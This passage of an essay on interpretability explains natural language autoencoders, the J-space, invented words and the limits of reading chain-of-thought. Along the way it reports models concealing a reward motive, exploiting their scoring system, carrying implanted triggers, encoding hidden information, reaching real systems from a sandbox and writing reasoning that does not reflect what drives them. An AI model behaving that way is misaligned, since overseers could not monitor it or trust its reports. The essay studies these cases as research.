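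Because the tiles have identification numbers, the person and the model don't have to describe a tile in the same way or agree on what would count as another tile of that kind. Someone who types "put ID0 on 0,0" refers to a specific tile and place, and the model will put the tile there.

*Challenges in Human-Agent Communication* (Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues, 2024) discusses AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks such as booking flights or repairing software. It uses "common ground" to mean only "operational alignments" between a person and an agent, without suggesting that the two understand things in a similar way. Even this kind of agreement needs checking. An agent asked to fix a bug might write a working repair that stops the program from running with older software, because it didn't account for the user's need for compatibility. The user sees that the bug is gone and may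 not discover the misunderstanding for weeks.

Checking is easiest when the result is visible and the standard is clear, as it is with four tiles. Judging whether a machine's advice is good is much harder. In a 2024 review that Poelitz and colleagues cite, Vaccaro and others found that people and AI systems working together did worse on average than the better of the two alone, especially when they had to make decisions. People who can't follow the reasons for a recommendation have little basis for deciding whether to overrule it.

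People often don't make sure they agree on reasons, even when they work with each other. Poelitz and colleagues describe an experiment by Monk and others in which people worked together on the layout of a bank and later had to recall both their solutions and the arguments for them. Giving them a shared place to write things down improved their memory of the arguments but made no significant difference to their memory of the solutions. Monk's explanation is that the partners had already made sure they agreed on the solutions, because the task required it, but had let an argument pass unless somebody objected. Someone working with a machine has the same incentive to settle the result and move on. To learn the reason as well, they would need a task that depends on it, such as predicting what the machine will recommend in a case they haven't discussed.

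## Methods that put a language model's internal states into words

AlphaZero could show the grandmasters what it would play, but it could not describe the ideas behind its moves. A language model produces sentences, so researchers have tried to obtain descriptions of its internal states in ordinary language. These descriptions are hard to check. When Claude 3.5 Haiku explained how it had added 36 and 59, it described a valid method of addition that differed from the one it had used.

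### Turning an activation into text and back

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, judge a description by whether another model can rebuild the original activation from it. Their method, developed at Anthropic, uses three copies of one language model:

1. The target model reads a text, and the researchers record one activation from a middle or later layer.
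2. The verbalizer receives a prompt asking for a description, with the activation inserted where a word would normally go. It writes a few short paragraphs.
3. The reconstructor sees only those paragraphs and produces a list of numbers, which should match the activation.

Training tries to reduce the loss

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert h-\mathrm{AR}(z)\rVert^2\right]$$

where *h* is the activation, *z* is the text and AR(*z*) is the reconstruction. To compute it, the researchers subtract one list from the other, square the differences, add them up and average the result over many activations. They then convert the loss into a share of variance explained:

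$$1-\frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2\right]}$$

Here *h̄* is the average activation. If guessing *h̄* every time gives an error of 0.40 and the reconstructions give an error of 0.08, the descriptions explain 1 − 0.08/0.40, or 80%, of the variance.

A newly copied verbalizer writes nonsense because it has never been given an activation in place of a word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and list the four or five things a language model would most need to consider when predicting what came next. They first trained the verbalizer to produce these summaries from the matching activations, and the reconstructor to do the reverse. After this stage, the reconstructions explained 0.3 to 0.4 of the variance in the activations. The main training then rewarded the verbalizer for descriptions that led to better reconstructions,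 which raised the share to between 0.6 and 0.8.

The loss doesn't require the text to make sense to people. Two networks trained only to pass information to each other can develop a private code, as the Sender and Receiver did in the naming game that worked on noise. In some early runs without the head start, the text became garbled even as the reconstructions improved. The later runs also included a penalty that kept the verbalizer's writing close to how it began.

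### Whether the descriptions mean what they seem to mean

If the verbalizer encoded hidden information in its choice or order of words, rewording the text should destroy that information. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues shuffled the points in each description, paraphrased them and translated them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, and the gap did not grow during training. Removing contradictory claims or cutting the text to two or three sentences made the reconstructions much worse, but those changes also remove information that anyone could read. The descriptions therefore seem to carry most of their information in their overt meaning. The test can't rule out associations that only language models make and that survive paraphrasing.

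The researchers also edited descriptions to see whether the model's behaviour would change to match. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, about a man who saw a carrot and had to grab it. At the line break, before the model had written anything, the description of its activation already mentioned a rabbit. They replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese". They then rebuilt one activation from the original description and another from the edited one, and added the difference between the two to the model's own activation. When this addition was strong enough, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit" and most often ended it with "mouse" or "house".

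This worked only about half the time, and some of the endings were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". The edit may simply have made the word "mouse" more likely, whether or not the model had a plan.

A second experiment avoids that problem. Researchers told Opus 4.6 in a prompt that even numbers would earn a reward, and then a user asked for an odd number. The model nearly always gave an even one and never mentioned the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and applied the difference between the two descriptions at a single point in the prompt, the model became much more likely to give an odd number. The edit changed the description of the situation, not the answer, so the description had probably captured something the model was using. However, small changes to the prompt altered the model's behaviour, and the original effect did not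 seem to appear in the publicly available version.

### False details that still help

Many statements in the descriptions are false. One description of the couplet quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the prompt. Another named a particular Korean chronicle, but the text discussed Korean historical records only in general. Claims about a text's theme were right more often than names or quotations, and claims that recurred at neighbouring points in the text were right more often than those that appeared once. Training did not reduce the rate of false claims.

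A reader can check claims about the text against the text itself, but has nothing comparable for claims about the model's processing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues indirectly tested one kind of claim, that the model was being evaluated. This claim appeared in the descriptions more often when the model really was being evaluated, and usually less often after the researchers rewrote the evaluation to look like ordinary use.

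In another case, an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, and the descriptions mentioned Russian long before the answer began. This suggested that the model had learned to guess a user's "real" language from faint clues. The researchers then confirmed this independently by finding training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language.

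Removing a true claim from a description usually harmed the reconstruction more than removing a false one. But false claims related to the topic helped more than unrelated ones, because even the name of the wrong Korean chronicle indicates that the text is about Korean history. The verbalizer and reconstructor can therefore achieve a high reconstruction score with a description that misleads a human reader about the details.

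### The share that the descriptions leave out

After training, the descriptions still left 20–40% of the variance unexplained. This could be due to limits of the method rather than limits of human language. The descriptions are under 500 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word), so they can't include everything, and the reconstructor may fail to use what they do include. The score was also still rising slowly when training stopped, so longer training would probably have reduced the unexplained variance.

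Variance also measures how large a pattern is, but a small pattern may decide the model's answer while a large one has little effect on it. So a score of 80% doesn't mean that the text accounts for 80% of what the model does.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider the possibility that some information is "unverbalizable". Their example is a model with an implanted trigger that changes its behaviour. The model may be unable to report the trigger even though other methods can detect it. But the trigger could be an ordinary phrase, and people would then have the concept even though the model could not report it.

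The head start makes alien concepts harder to find with this method. The instructions to Opus 4.5 suggested human categories, such as grammar, genre and the direction of a story, and the style of its summaries persisted through the rest of training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases, which they did not study carefully. If the target model used a distinction that people lack, the verbalizer would probably describe it with the nearest familiar words. Researchers could measure the influence of the head start by starting several verbalizers on summaries written according to very different principles, then comparing how they describe the same activations after the rest of training.

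The later training improved on the human-style summaries, roughly doubling the explained share. The resulting descriptions were also useful in a test. Researchers had deliberately trained a model to exploit errors in the system that scored its answers, and AI investigators had to discover this motive. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that investigators with the descriptions succeeded 12–15% of the time without seeing the model's training data, compared with less than 3% for investigators with other tools. Some descriptions named the invented study from which the model had learned about the errors. But the verbalizer began as a copy of that model, so it had also learned about the study and may have supplied some of this information from memory instead of reading it from the activation.

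### The J-space

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, start from the words a model might say and look for the internal patterns that make it likely to say them. They measure how a small change to an activation in one layer affects the final layer, at the same point in the text and at later points. They average this over 1,000 texts:

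$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

Here ℓ is the layer, *t* is the position of the change, and *t′* is the same position or a later one. The model's last step turns the final activation into a score for every token in its vocabulary. Combining that step with *J* gives one direction in the activations for each token, such as "lemon". The averaging is meant to exclude patterns that lead to "lemon" in only one text, so that the direction reflects a general readiness to output the word.

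The J-space consists of every activation you can get by adding a few of these directions, usually no more than 25. It can represent words that the model isn't about to say. In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to copy a sentence about a painting while working out 3² − 2. As it wrote "crookedly", the direction for "nine" became prominent in one set of layers and the direction for "seven" in later ones, although neither number appeared in the copied sentence.

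The J-space part of an activation never accounted for more than 10% of the variance, yet it strongly influenced what the model could report. Gurnee and colleagues asked the model to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. When they swapped the directions for "soccer" and "rugby", the model said it had thought of rugby. They then split a broader pattern for each concept into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it.

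| What the researchers exchanged | New item among the model's five likeliest answers |
|---|---|
| The J-space directions themselves | 88% |
| The part of the concept's pattern inside the J-space | 59% |
| The part outside the J-space | 5% |

The part of the concept inside the J-space typically accounted for only 6–7% of the concept's variance, and the researchers had scaled both parts to the same strength. When they also stopped the concept from re-entering the J-space in later layers, the part outside it had no effect. This is good evidence that a model's reports depend on a small portion of its internal activity, and another reason not to judge a pattern's importance by its variance.

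Most of what lies outside the J-space is probably ordinary. According to Anthropic, when researchers kept Claude from using the J-space, it still spoke fluently, used correct grammar and recalled simple facts, but it lost its more complex abilities. In another experiment by Gurnee and colleagues, the model read a passage in which the next word had to be an adjective. It supplied a suitable one, but the word "adjective" did not appear in its J-space. The word did appear there when the model was asked which part of speech would come next. The model had followed the same grammatical rule both times. When people speak, they also follow grammatical rules they couldn't name, so a state outside the J-space may still involve a familiar concept.

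The method can't find a concept that has no word, because each of its directions corresponds to a token in the vocabulary. Gurnee and colleagues note that it handles even familiar concepts poorly when they take more than one token to express. The method also doesn't show that the model applies a word to new cases as people do. The J-space therefore helps show what the model can report, but not whether people share the concepts in those reports.

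### The case for inventing words

If people and machines have different concepts, a description in existing words may hide the difference, so Hewitt and colleagues propose coining new words. They want these words to have a useful level of detail, since a word for one exact arrangement of chairs would almost never apply and a word like "thing" conveys too little.

One objection to coining new words is that a sufficiently long description in existing language can express any concept. Hewitt and colleagues agree that this may be possible but think it would be unworkable. Without the word "house", people would have to repeat its definition every time and couldn't form "houseboat" or "courthouse". This is a good argument that new words are convenient, but it doesn't support the claim in the paper's title that we can't understand AI with our existing vocabulary, because Hewitt and colleagues accept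 that a long description might be enough.

Other critics would prefer a complete map of a model's circuits, with as little abstraction as possible. Hewitt and colleagues reply that mapping every connection in a tiny worm's nervous system did not give biologists an understanding of it, and that nobody would try to explain a model atom by atom. They are probably right about large models. But researchers found a short explanation of the small network that added by turning around circles by studying its parts in detail, so mapping a model can also help researchers discover what they need a word for.

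Hewitt and colleagues add a new word to a language model's vocabulary, where it gets a list of numbers like any other word. They freeze the rest of the model and adjust the new list until prompts containing the word produce the desired kind of answer. One such word made the model Gemma vary its answers. When asked to guess a number from 1 to 9, Gemma normally favours 5 and 7 so strongly that it has only about a 20% chance of finding the right number in 100 guesses. The new word greatly improved its chances.

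That word conveyed a human concept to a machine. To convey a machine's concept to people, they trained a word on answers that Gemma itself had rated highly. Gemma rated answers that were "extremely good" in this new sense 3.8 on average, compared with 3.2 for answers that were "extremely not good". A person can use the word to get answers that Gemma rates highly without knowing Gemma's standard, much as the nurse could say "gloobish" while relying on the red light.

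### A "lack" answer

Once a model has learned a new word, researchers can ask it what the word means. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) trained a small version of Gemma on a word that made it answer in a single sentence. They then asked it for ten synonyms, and its list included "lack".

To test the synonym, they put it in place of the new word: "Give me a lack answer." Gemma's answers, which averaged 42.9 sentences without any such request, fell to 15.8 sentences. The training examples for the new word averaged 1.2 sentences, so "lack" covered about 65% of the distance:

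$$\frac{42.9-15.8}{42.9-1.2}\approx 0.65$$

When someone asked Gemma for a "lack" recipe for tiramisu, most of the recipe was "Mascarpone. Coffee. Ladyfingers. Repeat." The word also shortened answers from another model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, where the median length fell from 37 sentences to 4.

Hewitt and colleagues call "lack" a machine-only synonym because it produces short answers even though people see no such meaning in it. A person who knew this could use the word for that purpose. But a person who took "lack" as a definition would misunderstand the new word, even though a second machine would respond to it correctly. The experiment shows that a model's explanation can work well as an instruction even when people learn nothing from it.

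The researchers describe the experiment as informal. Google developed both models, so they may share the association because their training was similar. The form of the request may also explain part of the effect, since even "Give me a detailed answer" made Gemma's answers slightly shorter than usual. The word "record" made no difference, but trying many unrelated words in the same sentence would show how unusual "lack" is.

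The starting point matters here as well. Each new word began with the numbers of an existing word, either "accurate" or "single". The table shows the synonyms Gemma gave most often for each new word, and how far the best synonym moved Gemma's answers towards the training examples.

| What the new word produced | Starting word | Synonyms Gemma gave | Effect of the best one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-sentence answers | accurate | statement, declaration, record, text | 86% |
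| Short answers | accurate | exact, precise, accurate, identical | 57% |
| Long answers | accurate | detailed, extensive, lengthy, prolific | 13% |
| Refusals | single | ineffective, unproductive, inefficient, nonfunctional | 44% |
| Flattery | single | unmatched, unrivaled, uncommon, unique | 25% |
| Wrong answers | single | small, tiny, little, mini | 24% |
| Frequent use of "like" | single | solitary, lone, isolated, single | 5% |

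Several of these look like synonyms of the starting word. "Solitary" and "lone" are close to "single", and "exact" and "precise" are close to "accurate". Hewitt and colleagues give "unrivaled" as an example of a machine-only synonym for flattery, but it may partly come from the starting word "single". The synonyms for long answers and refusals are harder to explain this way, so training must have contributed to them.

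Longer explanations did much better. The researchers asked Gemma twelve questions about each word and had Gemini summarise the replies. Putting the summary in the prompt covered 83% of the distance on average, compared with 92% for the new words themselves. Gemini may have inferred some of the meanings from the style of Gemma's replies instead of their content. Hewitt and colleagues suspect this happened with the word that increased Gemma's use of "like".

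They also trained a word for answers that a stronger Gemini model would assign a higher probability than a reference answer, which is closer to a machine's own distinction. Gemma produced such answers 67% of the time with the new word, compared with 28% when given five examples instead. People can now use the word to ask for these answers, but most lack the concept behind it and wouldn't know how to recognise one.

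### Locating a state before interpreting it

Pierucci and colleagues suggest leaving words until last. Researchers would first identify an internal state by where it occurs and what it does, and give it an arbitrary name such as X. Only then would they ask what it means. A state is a candidate for an alien concept if it meets three criteria:

1. Researchers can find the same internal structure repeatedly across a defined set of contexts.
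2. Changing the structure has a reproducible effect on the model's computation or behaviour.
3. The available methods of interpretation give only a weak or unstable account of it, although the structure itself stays stable.

The second criterion is needed because a pattern can accompany something without the model using it. Pierucci and colleagues recommend comparing each change with a random change of the same size, and repeating the test on data not used to find the pattern. The effect doesn't have to be meaningful. For example, activating the state might make it more likely that the first and fifteenth words of an answer both contain the letter "a".

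Natural language autoencoders could help with the third criterion. If the verbalizer described a state differently in every text while the state kept having the same effects, researchers would have a reason to investigate further.

Pierucci and colleagues offer only hypothetical examples of alien concepts, and the experiments with autoencoders, the J-space and new words haven't found a real one. But those methods start from human summaries, existing words or chosen examples, so not finding one is only weak evidence that alien concepts don't exist.

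A state that meets all three criteria is one that nobody has translated so far, but that wouldn't prove the concept is alien in the strict sense. The chess concepts from AlphaZero also began as patterns that nobody had named, and the grandmasters still learned something from the examples. To argue that people can't learn a concept, researchers would have to try to teach it, using many examples presented in several ways.

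### Reading a model's written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text is much easier to read than an activation, and investigators could read it in the 2026 incidents that Pierucci and colleagues discuss. One difficulty in reconstructing what had happened was the amount of text. When the research organisation METR investigated an attack by OpenAI agents on the company Hugging Face, it had about 1,300 transcripts with the full reasoning, many of them extremely long.

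A model's written reasoning can also be readable without reliably describing what guides the model. Anthropic had told some of its models that they were working in a simulated environment with no internet access, but a faulty setup let them reach real systems. Claude Mythos 5 kept writing that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it wasn't. Making it clearer that the systems were real did not reliably change what the model did. Anthropic then revised its interpretation of the incident and warned against inferring what the model "believed" from its written reasoning alone.

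Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a simpler case, in which Opus 4.6 repeatedly gave wrong answers, such as 48, to a mathematical problem, although its written calculations kept arriving at the correct answer of 24. Those calculations would show a reader why 24 is right but not why the model answered 48. The researchers suspected that the model had memorised problems with wrong answers.

Written reasoning may also become less readable if training rewards only results, as happened to the language of Lee, Cho and Kiela's cooperating agents. The autoencoders' verbalizer also wrote steadily worse during training, because nothing directly rewarded good writing. In informal experiments, changing the reward formula produced clearer and more coherent text at the same level of reconstruction, although training took longer and the descriptions did slightly worse on another measure. This evidence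 is indirect, because a description of an activation is not a chain of thought, but it suggests that developers may be able to recover some readability with modest drawbacks.
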